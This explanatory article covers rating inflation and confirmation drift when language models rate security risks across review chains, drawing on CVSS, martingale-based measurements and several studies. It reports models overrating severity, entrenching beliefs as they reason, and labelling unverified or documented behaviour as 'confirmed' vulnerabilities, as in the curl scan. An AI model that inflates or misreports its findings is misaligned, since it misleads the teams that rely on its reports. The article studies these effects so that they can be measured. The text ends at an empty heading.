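# Rating inflation and confirmation drift in repeated AI-generated risk assessments

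## What an AI-generated risk rating is and how review chains produce it

An AI-generated risk rating is a label or number that an AI system, usually a large language model, gives to a possible harm so that people can decide how soon to deal with it. The harm might be a flaw in a program, a dangerous passage in a document or a weakness in a company's procedures. The clearest cases are in software security. According to *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026), platforms that pay outsiders to report flaws receive reports faster than software vendors can sort them, so interest in using language models to sort them is growing.

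After a model rates a risk, other models or people often handle the rating. A second model may check it, another may shorten the finding for a manager, and a person may sign it off. A pass is one complete reading and rating of the case, and a review chain is a sequence of passes in which later ones receive some output from earlier ones. A rating can rise along the chain, in severity or in stated confidence, even though nobody has learned anything new about the case. This is called rating inflation. Confirmation drift is the tendency of later passes to count an earlier verdict as evidence for itself and to assign it more confidence. Distinguishing either from a genuine correction requires a formal test that repeats the reviews while keeping the evidence fixed.

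In an invented example, a model reviewing a company's code notes that a debug file may contain a customer's access token, a string of characters that lets whoever holds it act as that customer. The model rates the problem Medium, with 50% confidence. A second model writes in a summary that the file "exposes tokens". A reviewer reads the summary and rates the problem High, with 80% confidence. The final report lists it as "Critical, confirmed", although nobody has opened the file.

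### Severity, likelihood and confidence

The example involves three different quantities. Severity is how bad the harm would be, which here depends on what a stranger could do with the token. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, here that someone who can reach the file reads it and uses the token within, say, a year. Confidence is the chance that the finding is true, here that the file really holds a token. The model's 50% is a confidence rating. Opening the file would show whether it holds a token, but wouldn't settle the severity or likelihood of harm.

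The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) from NIST, the American standards agency, treats risk as a function of how much harm an event would do and how likely it is. Likelihood combines the chance that the event begins with the chance that it then does damage. A table combines this likelihood with the level of harm, called impact, to give the risk rating. A High-impact event is a High risk if its likelihood is High, a Moderate risk if Moderate, and a Low risk if Low.

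NIST has separate scales for the severity of a flaw, for impact and for risk, and on each of them "High" corresponds to 80 to 95 points out of 100. A flaw may be rated High in severity because an attacker could easily exploit it, whereas High impact means severe or catastrophic harm. A reader who sees only "High" on a ticket can't tell which scale the rater used, and none of the three measures confidence. The guide also has a scale for how relevant a threat is, on which "Confirmed" means that the organisation has itself seen the event or attack technique, and nothing about the debug file meets that definition.

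Commercial tools define severity levels differently. Claude Security, for example, uses a model from the AI company Anthropic to scan a customer's code for flaws. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* defines a Critical flaw as one that anybody can exploit over the network, without a login or any action by a victim, and that lets the attacker both read and change data. This definition combines ease of attack with size of harm, which is common practice. An earlier version of *Use Claude Security* also rated as Low any finding that "lacks a concrete demonstrated attack path", which is a criterion about the strength of the evidence. A grave flaw with weak evidence and a trivial flaw with strong evidence could therefore both be rated Low, and the grave flaw's rating could later rise legitimately if better evidence emerged. The newer criteria omit this clause, and Anthropic's product page, *Claude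 Security*, describes severity and confidence as separate ratings.

### How CVSS turns judgments into a score

The most widely used severity scale in software security is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. Feng and colleagues explain that the base score in version 3 depends on eight metrics. Four describe how hard the attack is: where the attacker must be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether a victim has to do something. Three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth, Scope, records whether the attack reaches beyond the security authority of the flawed component. An assessor picks a value for each metric from a short list. Each value has a fixed weight, and a fixed formula calculates the score from these weights. The score maps to a level: None (0.0), Low (0.1 to 3.9),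 Medium (4.0 to 6.9), High (7.0 to 8.9) or Critical (9.0 to 10.0).

For a flaw that stays within its own component, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* give the calculation as

Base score = round up ( minimum of [ Impact + Exploitability ] and 10 )

with rounding to one decimal place. Where Scope changes, the formula multiplies the sum by 1.08 and uses a different curve for Impact. If Impact is zero, so is the score.

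Suppose the debug file does hold a token that opens confidential data, and that an attacker needs an ordinary account on the same machine to read the file. Impact is then about 3.6 and Exploitability about 1.8, and the score rounds up to 5.5, a Medium. If anyone on the internet can fetch the file without logging in, Exploitability rises to about 3.9 and the score to 7.5, a High. If the token also gives the attacker full power to change data, Impact rises to about 5.2 and the score to 9.1, a Critical. Each increase depends on a fact that somebody could check, but in the invented chain the label rose from Medium to High to Critical without anyone checking anything.

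*Vulnerability Metrics*, from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known flaws, states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk". NVD staff assess only the base metrics, which describe the flaw itself and leave out the circumstances of any particular organisation. When information is missing, they assume the worst, so a flaw published without any details receives 10.0. The older Claude Security criteria instead put undemonstrated findings at the bottom of the scale, which suggests that a severity score may partly reflect how its makers handle what they don't know.

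### What an LLM judge reads, and why two runs differ

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or classifies a text, a finding or another model's output. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical set-up. The judge receives a task, an answer and a scoring guide, and it returns a score from 0 to 5, a decision on whether to accept the answer, and a short rationale.

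All of this reaches the judge through its context window, the text the model can take into account in a single call. The window may hold instructions, the material to be judged, documents, tool results and earlier turns of the conversation. The model has no other record of the case, so if the debug file is not in the window and the model has no tool to open it, the rating has to rest on what somebody else wrote about the file.

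Earlier ratings enter the same way. Kapetanovic and colleagues list three routes: a tag attached to a revised piece of work, a label from a previous stage in the pipeline, and the model's own verdict from an earlier round. The tag can be very short. In their experiment, it was a heading, a line with the attempt number, and a line with the prior score.

Two runs on the same input can still produce different ratings. A language model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software usually draws one of them at random. If "Medium" has a probability of 60% and "High" has 40% when the model chooses the rating, about two runs in five will return High. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely fragments. Even at zero, small numerical differences on the servers can change the result when two options are nearly tied. Tools that explore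 a codebase on their own vary further, because one run may open files that the next doesn't. Anthropic tells customers that its scans are "stochastic by design" for this reason. A one-step increase in the rating between two runs may therefore be due to chance.

### Three ways of arranging the passes

The simplest arrangement is to ask the same model again. If the second request comes in the same conversation, the context window already holds the first rating and the reasoning behind it. A fresh call can leave them out. Claude Security includes a similar second look, in which the model critically reviews its own findings before people see them. A 2026 scan of curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, also included one. Somebody with access to Anthropic's Mythos model ran the scan, and *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), a post by curl's lead developer, reproduces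 the method note. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the main session then checked each candidate flaw against the source code before recording it. Simply asking the model "are you sure?" does not require it to go back to the evidence in this way.

In a longer chain, different models or people find, summarise, review and approve. The stages of the token example pass on very little:

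| Stage | Receives | Passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Finder | The company's code | "May contain a customer's access token"; Medium, 50% |
| Summariser | The finder's note | "The file exposes tokens" |
| Reviewer | The summary | High, 80% |
| Approver | The reviewer's rating | "Critical, confirmed" |

Working products provide more than this. Each finding in Claude Security includes a severity level, the files and line numbers the model cites, how the attack would work, the model's justification for the finding, and a history of changes. A team can also send findings to its own tracking system, where the approver sees only the fields the team copies. A page of preconditions is easier to omit than a severity label, which fits into any ticket.

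A chain can also contain a stage that produces evidence. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a rival product that builds up context from the customer's code, checks likely flaws against it, and validates the promising ones before people see them. OpenAI explains validation as an attempt to reproduce the flaw in an isolated environment. If the attempt succeeds, the next stage receives an observation that no earlier pass had. For the debug file, the equivalent would be to run the program and look at what it writes.

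The remaining arrangement has several models rate one case and combines their ratings by an average, a vote or some other rule. The models may work separately, or they may read one another's answers and revise their own. The combining stage may receive full arguments or only numbers. The models' inputs matter a good deal, because three models that each read "the file exposes tokens" can agree on High without any of them having had access to the file.

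### What wrong ratings cost

The first harm is that teams fix flaws in the wrong order. A team with time to fix two flaws this week will take the top two on its list, and a debug file marked Critical pushes another flaw down. Feng and colleagues argue that the direction of errors matters more than their number, because random errors in both directions degrade the sorting gradually, whereas systematic inflation "silently reorders the remediation queue". This reordering happens only if the inflation is uneven, since raising every score by the same amount would keep the list in order. Review chains are likely to inflate scores unevenly, because a case reviewed four times has more chances to rise than one reviewed twice. Even a uniform rise would move some cases into Critical, a rating that triggers deadlines and emergency procedures at many organisations.

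Needless alarm is the more visible harm. A leak of access tokens labelled "confirmed" may mean cancelling the tokens, calling in engineers at night and writing to customers. Even if none of that happens, somebody has to spend time finding out that the label was wrong. The curl scan listed five "Confirmed security vulnerabilities". *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* reports that the project's security team spent a number of hours on them and kept one, of low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers, and the last was an ordinary bug. The post contains no earlier ratings, so the four may have been wrong from the first pass, and the case is not evidence of drift. The scan also described about twenty other bugs, with barely any false positives by the developer's account. OpenAI acknowledged over-reported severity in its own product when it released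 Codex Security as a research preview. It said it had cut the rate of such findings by more than 90%, which is a relative figure from the vendor itself.

Over time, people also stop believing the ratings that are right. Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, a model since followed by Mythos 5. In an update on the project, Anthropic reported on 1,752 of the 6,202 suspected flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six independent security firms, found that 90.6% of the 1,752 were real flaws but only 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. The unreviewed cases may differ, but 493 of the reviewed ones were real flaws with an inflated rating. A maintainer who has met a few of these has reason to discount the next "Critical", because the label doesn't distinguish them from the 1,094 flaws that deserved a high or critical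 rating.

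## When a higher rating counts as drift

To show drift, somebody has to compare ratings of the same case, on the same evidence, from one pass to the next. Checking whether the final rating is correct isn't enough, because a rating can be too high from the start, as may have happened with the flaws that Mythos Preview overrated, or can rise to the correct level.

Write r₁ for the rating after one pass and r₂ for the rating after the next. A review process has rating inflation if

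E [ r₂ − r₁ | evidence unchanged ] > 0

where E stands for the expected value, the average over many cases and many runs. "Evidence unchanged" means that the later pass has no observation, test result or document that the earlier pass couldn't have used. A second opinion isn't new evidence, and neither is a summary of the first.

The definition uses an average, so it describes a process, not a single finding. The rise in the debug-file example is a good reason to open the file, but one chain can't show that the process generally inflates ratings. An average rise of 10 points across a hundred such chains could show this. Severity and confidence need separate averages because either can rise without the other.

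### Other reasons for a high or rising rating

Overrating means giving a rating above an agreed reference on a single pass. A model that rates every finding 10 points too high and keeps the same ratings on later passes overrates without inflating. If a model instead starts 10 points too low and rises to the correct rating, it inflates under the definition above, even though its last rating is its best. A positive average change therefore shows only that ratings rose on average, and a reference rating is needed to judge whether the rise made them worse.

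If the same model rates the same evidence twice, with the same instructions and without seeing its first answer, both ratings come from the same distribution. Random variation can make them differ, but the expected difference is zero, however widely single runs scatter. Repeating the rating can measure this scatter, but it can't remove overrating. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, had five models score written explanations of why some kinds of merchant are riskier than others, with ten scoring passes over each fixed text. In one example, GPT-5.1 gave a text by Claude 4.5 Sonnet an average of 9.02 out of 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.12. Yet the model judges as a group scored 0.46 points above 26 payment-industry experts who used the same scoring guide. These scores measure the quality of the explanations, not the level of risk. The researchers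 also prompted the judge to make the ten passes and report their mean and spread itself, so scores from ten separate calls might scatter more.

Chance can still make ratings rise on average if a team re-reviews only its lowest-rated findings. Some of those findings were rated low by chance, and they will on average get a higher rating the second time. Teams more often re-review only their Criticals, in which case chance pulls the second ratings down and can hide real inflation.

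A change of rater can also move the average, because one model or person may rate the same evidence more harshly than another. Finally, a revision can be based on new evidence. If a tool reproduces the suspected attack, for example, a large increase may be correct.

### Why a rational reviewer can't predict its own next move

The standard for a justified revision comes from probability theory. If p₁ is a reasoner's present probability for a claim and p₂ its probability after more thought or evidence, the martingale property requires

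E [ p₂ − p₁ | p₁ ] = 0

for every value of p₁. Anyone who expects to be surer tomorrow already has a reason to be surer today, and should move now. The property allows large changes as long as their direction isn't predictable in advance.

Suppose a reviewer is 80% confident that the debug file holds a token, and somebody is about to open it. If the 80% is well founded, confidence will rise to 100% in four out of five such cases and drop to zero in the fifth, so the average stays at 80%. Because confidence rises in most cases, a team that only counts rises and falls would see inflation where there is none. The team needs to test the average change instead.

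The property applies directly to confidence, which is a probability. It applies to severity only when the rating is the rater's best estimate of the harm. NVD assumes the worst case when information is missing, so the score of a flaw published without details tends to fall once details arrive. That fall is predictable because the policy is cautious, not because anyone reasoned badly.

### An overlooked line and a worked-out consequence

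Suppose the second model finds a line of code that the first missed, and the line shows that the program writes the full token to the file. The line isn't new evidence, because the first model was also given that code. But the higher rating may still be correct, and it would be unreasonable to tell the second model to ignore the line.

The average change in rating across many findings resolves most of the difficulty. Overlooked lines can lower a rating as well as raise it. For example, another line may delete the file after each run or cut the token to its last four characters. If first ratings properly allow for what a quick reading misses, the rises and falls cancel out. If second passes nearly always find aggravating lines, something is wrong with one of the passes. The second may have instructions to look for reasons to worry, or the first may start too low because it skims. Comparing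 the ratings with a careful reference rating can separate these explanations. If the first pass starts too low, the remedy is to fix that pass.

When a tool chooses which files to open, a file counts as overlooked if the first model could have opened it but didn't. If a later pass reads a file that the first model didn't have permission to open, that file counts as new evidence.

A reviewer may also work out a consequence of facts that everybody already had. For example, one document may show that the program writes its debug file to a certain folder, and another that the web server publishes that folder. Together, these facts mean that anyone on the internet can fetch the file, which moved the score from 5.5 to 7.5 in the earlier CVSS example. Such a change can be justified without any new observation, because real reasoners, unlike ideal ones, need time to draw conclusions. The same averaging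 still applies, so a rater who knows that further thought usually raises its numbers should already have raised them.

In a single case, a consequence differs in practice from a restatement because the reviewer can write down the step that led to it, and somebody else can check that step. The reviewer who combines the two documents can do this, but "On reflection this is very serious" is a restatement because it gives no step to check.

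### The Martingale Score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the property into a measurement. They took a large number of questions, recorded a model's belief before and after reasoning, and fitted a straight line:

change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × prior belief + error

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, which should be zero under the martingale property. A positive slope means that higher prior beliefs gain more, or lose less, than lower ones, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. With a slope of 0.1, a claim that starts at 80% gains 5 points more than one that starts at 30%.

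The experiment covered six models: GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. All are older than the leading models of late 2026. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from the ChangeMyView forum, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper, given its abstract and reviews. Each model worked under three conditions: no system prompt, a prompt to think critically, and a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. A separate judge, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and assigned a probability after each step. The models received no outside evidence between steps, so the setup resembles re-reviewing a case on fixed evidence. However, the steps are parts of one answer, while each pass in a review chain is a separate, complete reading.

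When the models reasoned step by step (chain of thought), 51 of the 54 setups had a positive slope. The three exceptions were all in paper review, under the prompt to argue only for the existing belief. The reported mean slopes were 0.103 for contested opinions, 0.086 for paper review and 0.037 for forecasting. The paper-review figure matches the mean of the 18 slopes' absolute values. With the minus signs kept, the mean is 0.057, a third smaller.

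These slopes apply to a single reasoning step, and He and colleagues warn that their effects may accumulate. If beliefs move away from 50% and the slope stays at 0.1, a belief of 75% rises by 2.5 points in the first step and reaches about 90% after five. This is only an illustration, since the turning point may not be 50% and the slope may not stay constant.

The results were weaker when two copies of a model debated opposite sides. On forecasting, 12 of the 18 debate slopes were negative and none differed significantly from zero. In paper review, all the slopes were positive, with a high of 0.25, so the forecasting result doesn't extend to matters of judgment. Asking the model to be critical of its own opinion made little difference. The mean slope was 0.072 with the prompt and 0.075 without it, well within the margin of error. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the six models built for long reasoning,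 showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, so the exact slopes may not hold for newer systems.

Setups with more entrenchment tended to produce worse forecasts. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Lower is better, and a constant answer of 50% earns 0.25. In the step-by-step forecasting setups, a slope of zero corresponded to a Brier score just under 0.25, and a slope of 0.04 to a score above 0.25. This link is a correlation across setups, even with controls for model, prompt and subject, although they describe it as causal. Weak knowledge of a question could produce both the one-sided reasoning and the poor forecast. They did not demonstrate the link in paper review, and they attribute this to noisy acceptance decisions.

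The measurement is also somewhat uncertain. GPT-4o's belief readings correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of three other models, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people who each checked 20 problems or fewer. But all of these judges could share a tendency to become more confident as one-sided text accumulates, in which case part of the slope would come from GPT-4o's judging.

### What the slope misses

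For risk ratings, the score has a more basic limit because it doesn't measure whether ratings rise on average. If every finding rises by 5 points on review, so that 30 becomes 35, 50 becomes 55, and 80 becomes 85, ratings have inflated, but the slope is zero because the change is the same for every starting value. The intercept, β₀, captures the whole rise. The slope can also be positive when the average rating hasn't moved, as when findings above 50 rise and findings below 50 fall by matching amounts.

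He and colleagues prove that a reasoner with the martingale property has a slope of zero, but the converse doesn't hold. A complete test has to include the mean change, which the fitted line gives as

mean change = β₀ + β₁ × mean prior rating

When the slope isn't zero, the intercept alone doesn't give the average change, because it is the predicted change for a finding that starts at 0, and few findings do. The published tables list slopes but no mean changes, so the 51 positive results show that changes were predictable from the starting point, but don't establish that beliefs rose on average. In a security queue, predictable changes can also produce an average rise, because a weak suspicion often never reaches a second reviewer. If only findings above 50% go forward and beliefs move away from 50%, nearly all of those beliefs will rise.

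Noise in the first rating adds a further distortion. Suppose a model's ratings of different findings have a standard deviation of 20 points, and repeated ratings of a single finding scatter by 10. Nothing really changes between passes. A finding that drew a high first rating by luck will tend to fall on the second, and one that drew a low rating will tend to rise. The fitted slope is then

− noise variance / (true variance + noise variance) = −100 / (400 + 100) = −0.2

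A real slope of 0.1 would be measured as −0.12, so entrenchment would look like its opposite. Independent noise of this kind would have made the slopes in *Martingale Score* too small. The mean change isn't biased this way, because errors that average zero cancel out.

A second blind rating largely corrects the slope. The analyst places each finding on the horizontal axis by one blind rating and measures the change from the other, so the same random error can't affect both. In the example, the slope comes out at 0.08, which is slightly too flat but has the right sign. Sunkavalli (2026) used the same method in *LLM Judges as Raters*, an audit of models that grade essays. The models appeared to overrate weak essays and underrate strong ones, which is the pattern that noise in the human reference scores would produce on its own. Sunkavalli then grouped English essays by one human's score and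 compared the models' scores with a second human's. The pattern held in two of four essay sets, disappeared in another and reversed in the last.

### When the rater changes between passes

The essay audit, an August 2026 preprint by an independent researcher, matters here mainly because it shows how much AI judges differ in strictness, meaning how harshly a rater scores on average. Twelve models from four providers scored 977 Portuguese practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each model scored every essay three times. On the Portuguese essays, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, averaged 30 points above the human reference, and the strictest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 below it, a spread of 219 points. On the English essays, the spread was 15% to 33% of the scale, while two trained humans differed by about 1%.

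Common measures of quality don't reveal this. All twelve judges had correlations with the human scores between 0.47 and 0.56, because a correlation depends on how a judge orders the essays and doesn't change when a constant number of points is added or subtracted. Averaging several runs doesn't help either, because a strict judge's average score is more stable but still strict.

Strictness also changed between versions, in no consistent direction. Average scores rose by 45 points from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by 133 from 4.5 to 4.6. They fell by 19 from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored 125 points above Nova Lite, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 71 below Llama 3.3. All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. The models ran on one hosting platform, so a change in the provider's software could account for part of a shift, but a customer who uses the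 hosted model gets the combined effect either way.

Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli registered the hypothesis that an update would cause "silent drift", changing strictness but not agreement with human graders, so that anyone who monitored only agreement would miss it. The data refuted this, because agreement also changed in four of the five comparisons. The fifth was inconclusive. A team that monitors agreement therefore has some chance of noticing an update, but it can't determine from agreement alone which way the scores moved or by how much.

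Given these numbers, changing the model during a review chain can look like drift or hide it. A model that marks essays harshly would presumably rate risks higher, though there is no reason to expect the same 133 points on another task. If the model is updated between a first pass in spring and a second in autumn, the new version alone could still account for a rise of ordinary size. Something similar happened in August 2026, when Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a comparative index of AI models, upgraded the models that grade its tests. It reported slightly higher scores and attributed them to more robust grading.

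Anthropic's measure of its own research is a harder case. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI, as rated by Anthropic's own models. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the models base their ratings on Slack messages and other internal records, using a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI collaborates under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. The share of work rated AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

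August's work was different and the evidence changed with it, so the higher rating isn't drift in the sense defined above. It is unclear how much of the rise comes from the work and how much from the rater, or whether the same model rated both months' records. If a newer Claude rated August, it may have interpreted "leads" differently from its predecessor, and the index would be sensitive to the difference. In August, more than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or above and none AL5, so at least 64% was at AL3, directly below the line. A slightly more generous rater could move much of that work above the line.

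Independent evidence suggests that the work did change. The evaluation organisation METR studied the company's progress in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's conclusion that progress was roughly twice as fast as before, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, probably mostly because AI was doing the research. That makes a real increase in AI-led work plausible, but it can't confirm a figure of 26%, because speed of progress and share of work are different quantities. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. One model version could rate both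 months' records with the dates removed. If it rated far more than 1% of February's work as AL4, a change in the rater would explain part of the rise.

### How to run a repeat-review test

A repeat-review test sends the same cases through review again with their evidence frozen. The files, documents and tool results have to be identical copies, and the model version and settings have to stay fixed for each role. Every pass starts in a fresh conversation. Four conditions separate the possible causes:

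| Condition | What the later pass receives | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Blind repeat | The evidence and the first pass's instructions | A mean change near zero; the scatter is random variation |
| Blind review | The evidence and the reviewer's instructions | The effect of a different reviewer or different instructions |
| Chain review | The same, plus the earlier rating and comments | The extra rise over blind review |
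| Review with new evidence | The same as chain review, plus a real test result | Whether ratings move when they should, in both directions |

Suppose first ratings average 50, blind reviews 58 and chain reviews 65. Of the 15-point rise along the chain, eight points come from the reviewer or its instructions and would appear even if the reviewer had never seen the earlier rating. The other seven come from the earlier output, either through anchoring or because the reviewer counts the earlier verdict as evidence. Without the blind reviews, we would attribute all 15 points to the chain. We also need the new-evidence condition, because a reviewer that copies whatever rating it receives is useless but shows no drift.

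In many real chains, the reviewer sees only a summary. The team can add a condition that reproduces this, but it should report those results separately because a rise in the rating may occur because the summariser left out caveats.

The team should choose its cases before looking at any ratings, or draw them from every level of the scale, so that chance doesn't push the second ratings in one direction. The set should include findings known to be false. It shouldn't consist mainly of Critical findings, because a finding rated 9.8 out of 10 has almost no room to rise.

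The number of cases depends on how small a rise matters. For a comparison of paired ratings with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the approximate requirement is

number of cases ≈ 7.9 × ( s / d )²

where d is the average rise to be detected and s is the standard deviation of the changes from case to case. If s is 15 points, a rise of 5 needs about 70 cases and a rise of 2 about 440. The essay audit gives a practical comparison. Scoring 20 essays under both the old and the new version caught four of the five version shifts at least 86% of the time, while the smallest, 19 points in 1,000, needed about 100 essays. Sunkavalli also ran the check on pairs of runs from a single version, where any alarm had to be false, and got alarms in 4% to 6% of trials. A risk team can do the same with its blind repeats.

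Repeated runs of one case can't replace additional cases, because they reduce the random part of s but not the differences between findings. The cases should come from several codebases, since ratings for findings from the same codebase may rise together. Drift is easier to detect in longer chains of re-reviews because small rises add up. If ratings rise by an average of 2 points at each of four re-reviews, the total rise from first pass to last is 8 points, and about 28 cases would be enough to detect it if s were still 15.

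The main result is the mean change in chain review minus the mean change in blind review, with its confidence interval, calculated separately for severity and confidence. The slope, corrected with a second blind rating, shows whether findings that start high rise more than the rest. A team should also report how many findings crossed from one level to the next, since a small rise, such as from 6.8 to 7.1, can turn a Medium into a High. With only 20 cases and an s of 15, the interval extends about 7 points either side of the mean, so "no significant change" would not rule out a rise of 5 points at every pass.

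## Why first ratings are often too high

If the first pass rates a finding too high and later stages copy that rating, the error carries through to the final report. Someone who compares only the final report with a reference cannot tell whether the rating started too high or drifted upward during review.

Forwarding only the high ratings can make inflation worse. Suppose a model rates 100 flaws that all deserve Medium. It rates 80 correctly, 10 High and 10 Low, and sends only the Highs to a reviewer. The model's errors balance out, but every flaw the reviewer sees is rated too high. If the model tends to overrate flaws on the first pass, the reviewer gets even more of these.

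### Eight models on 240 bug reports

The most direct evidence on first severity ratings comes from the October 2026 study by Feng and colleagues. They used 240 reports from Huntr, a platform that pays outsiders to find flaws in AI software. For each report, the vendor and the reporter had agreed on a value for every CVSS metric. By those values, 43 of the flaws were Critical, 77 High, 94 Medium and 25 Low, and one scored zero.

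The researchers gave the full reports to eight models: DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, two sizes of Llama 3.1, and small versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral. All are older than the leading models of late 2026. The researchers used four prompts: a plain request for a score, a request to reason through the metrics first, a request with one worked example, and a request with both the reasoning step and the example. DeepSeek-R1 reasons without being told to, so they didn't use the two reasoning prompts with it, which left 30 combinations of model and prompt. Each rating was made in a single pass, so the errors are overrating, not drift.

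The best set-ups, one with GPT-4o and one with the larger Llama, assigned the correct level to 49.58% of the reports. Always answering Medium would have scored 39.17%. With 240 reports, each model's accuracy is uncertain by about six points either way. Prompt wording made little difference to the large models; GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 44.58% to 49.58% across prompts. Training a small model on other reports raised accuracy to 56.25%, but the researchers chose the training settings using the same 240 reports, so they treat that figure as an upper bound.

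The models' scores were mostly too high. Depending on the set-up, they scored between 45.4% and 91.0% of the reports too high and between 7.2% and 47.9% too low. In the set-up where 47.9% of the scores were too low, at most 52.1% can have been too high, so the errors were close to balanced. Feng and colleagues' conclusion that models overestimate far more often than they underestimate therefore can't be true of every set-up. These rates also count any difference as an error, even a tenth of a point. The share of ratings that were wrong by two levels or more ranged from 5.0% to 41.6%.

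With one worked example in the prompt, each model rated at most ten reports Low, and none recognised more than one of the 25 that were Low. Seven of the eight models used High more often than the agreed scores did. Some of this would happen without any upward bias, because an unsure rater who picks the likeliest level will seldom choose one that applies to a tenth of the cases. However, half of the flaws were High or Critical and only 26 were below Medium, so a rater who hedged toward Medium would have underrated many more reports than it overrated. The models as a group overrated more reports than they underrated.

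### Three ways of misreading a report

To look for causes, Feng and colleagues compared the models' stated reasons with the agreed metrics on four reports, three chosen at random and the one that scored zero. They found three recurring errors, all of which raise the score.

One reason first ratings are often too high is that models treat possible harm as harm the report has shown. One report described a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite files, and its author added that an attacker could, for instance, plant login keys. The agreed value for damage to confidentiality was None, because the flaw discloses no data. Every model that gave a usable answer chose High. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned that overwriting files lets the attacker run code, and that running code exposes data. Adding a second High impact in this way can raise a score from 7.5 to 9.1, as in the earlier CVSS example.

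A much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did something similar on a report about a website that let users change their e-mail address without entering a password. It reasoned that an attacker could change the address, request a password reset and take over the account, and it scored the flaw 6.1. The reporter had not claimed this. NVD had published 3.5 for the same flaw, but the score agreed on Huntr was 8.1, because the vendor and the reporter had counted the takeover themselves. The model's score was therefore 2.6 points too high by NVD's score or 2.0 too low by Huntr's. The takeover is a reasonable concern, but CVSS doesn't settle how far along a chain of consequences an assessor should go. The two published scores also differed on two of the other three reports, but only by about half a point. If the Huntr scores contain this error too, the study understates how much the models overrate.

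The second error concerns the Scope metric, which records whether an attack crosses an authorisation boundary. A model takes large harm as a sign that it does. The CVSS specification gives the example of a flaw in Microsoft Word that lets an attacker compromise all the system files on a computer. Scope is Unchanged because Word and the files it can reach are under the same authority, but all eight models answered Changed. A current model answered correctly, though it may have remembered the published example. For the debug file from the earlier sections, this error would raise the score from 5.5 to 6.5.

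Models don't always make this mistake. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on more than 31,000 short catalogue descriptions of flaws, with a median length of 271 characters. GPT-5 did best, with about 79% of individual metrics correct. This is compatible with much lower accuracy on whole reports, since eight independent metrics at 79% would all be correct only 15% of the time. On Scope, most of the models leaned toward Unchanged. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 were in both studies, so the long reports, with their emphatic accounts of damage, may trigger the error. But the paper also found that models often chose Network when the attacker had to be on the machine, and no user interaction when the attack needed some. Network, no interaction and Unchanged are the most common values in the catalogue. The first two raise the score and the third lowers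 it, so part of the apparent bias toward severity may be a bias toward common values.

The third error is to treat missing information as the worst case. Model responses often noted that a report was incomplete and then rated it higher, a choice GPT-4o's response described as conservative. Feng and colleagues hold that under CVSS, assessors should score only what the report supports. But NVD assumes the worst when details are missing, and the CVSS user guide recommends a "reasonable worst case" for flaws in code libraries, where the severity depends on which programs use the library. A model that does the same is following one of two accepted policies. The problem is that a reviewer who later sees a score of 9.8 can't tell that part of it reflects missing information.

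The three categories are based on four reports. Across the full set, Feng and colleagues measured the direction of the errors but not how often each cause occurred.

### Whether a low score requires proof of absence

Feng and colleagues also offer a more general reason why first ratings tend to be too high. A high score needs only one plausible route to serious harm, but a low score requires ruling out every worse route, and reports rarely include enough information to do that. A report on the debug file can show that the file holds a token, but it is unlikely to show that no web server publishes the folder, no backup copies it elsewhere and no other program reads it.

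This uncertainty justifies some increase. Suppose a report leaves five worse routes open, each independently with a 10% chance of being real. The chance that at least one is real is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A rater who averages over the possibilities should score the flaw above what the report has shown. Low is still the best single guess, because there is a 59% chance that none of the routes exists. Averaging explains why a careful rater would hesitate over Low, but not why the models almost never chose it, unless they also overestimated how likely the worse routes were.

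The study's results loosely fit this argument. The models did worst on file upload flaws, where the typical set-up got 28.6% of severity levels right, compared with 62.5% for access control flaws. The severity of an upload flaw depends on what the uploaded file can do on the server, and reports seldom include that information. But low accuracy doesn't show that the models rated the flaws too high, and most categories contained only 5 to 18 reports.

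For example, the Mythos scan of curl reported three "confirmed" vulnerabilities that were really documented behaviour. According to *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, the scan counted the code in two source directories, and the code alone made the behaviour look like a flaw. A proper test would give a model the same reports with and without verified facts of this kind and check whether the Low ratings return. Feng and colleagues list how to supply such facts as an open problem.

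### Overrating when nothing is missing

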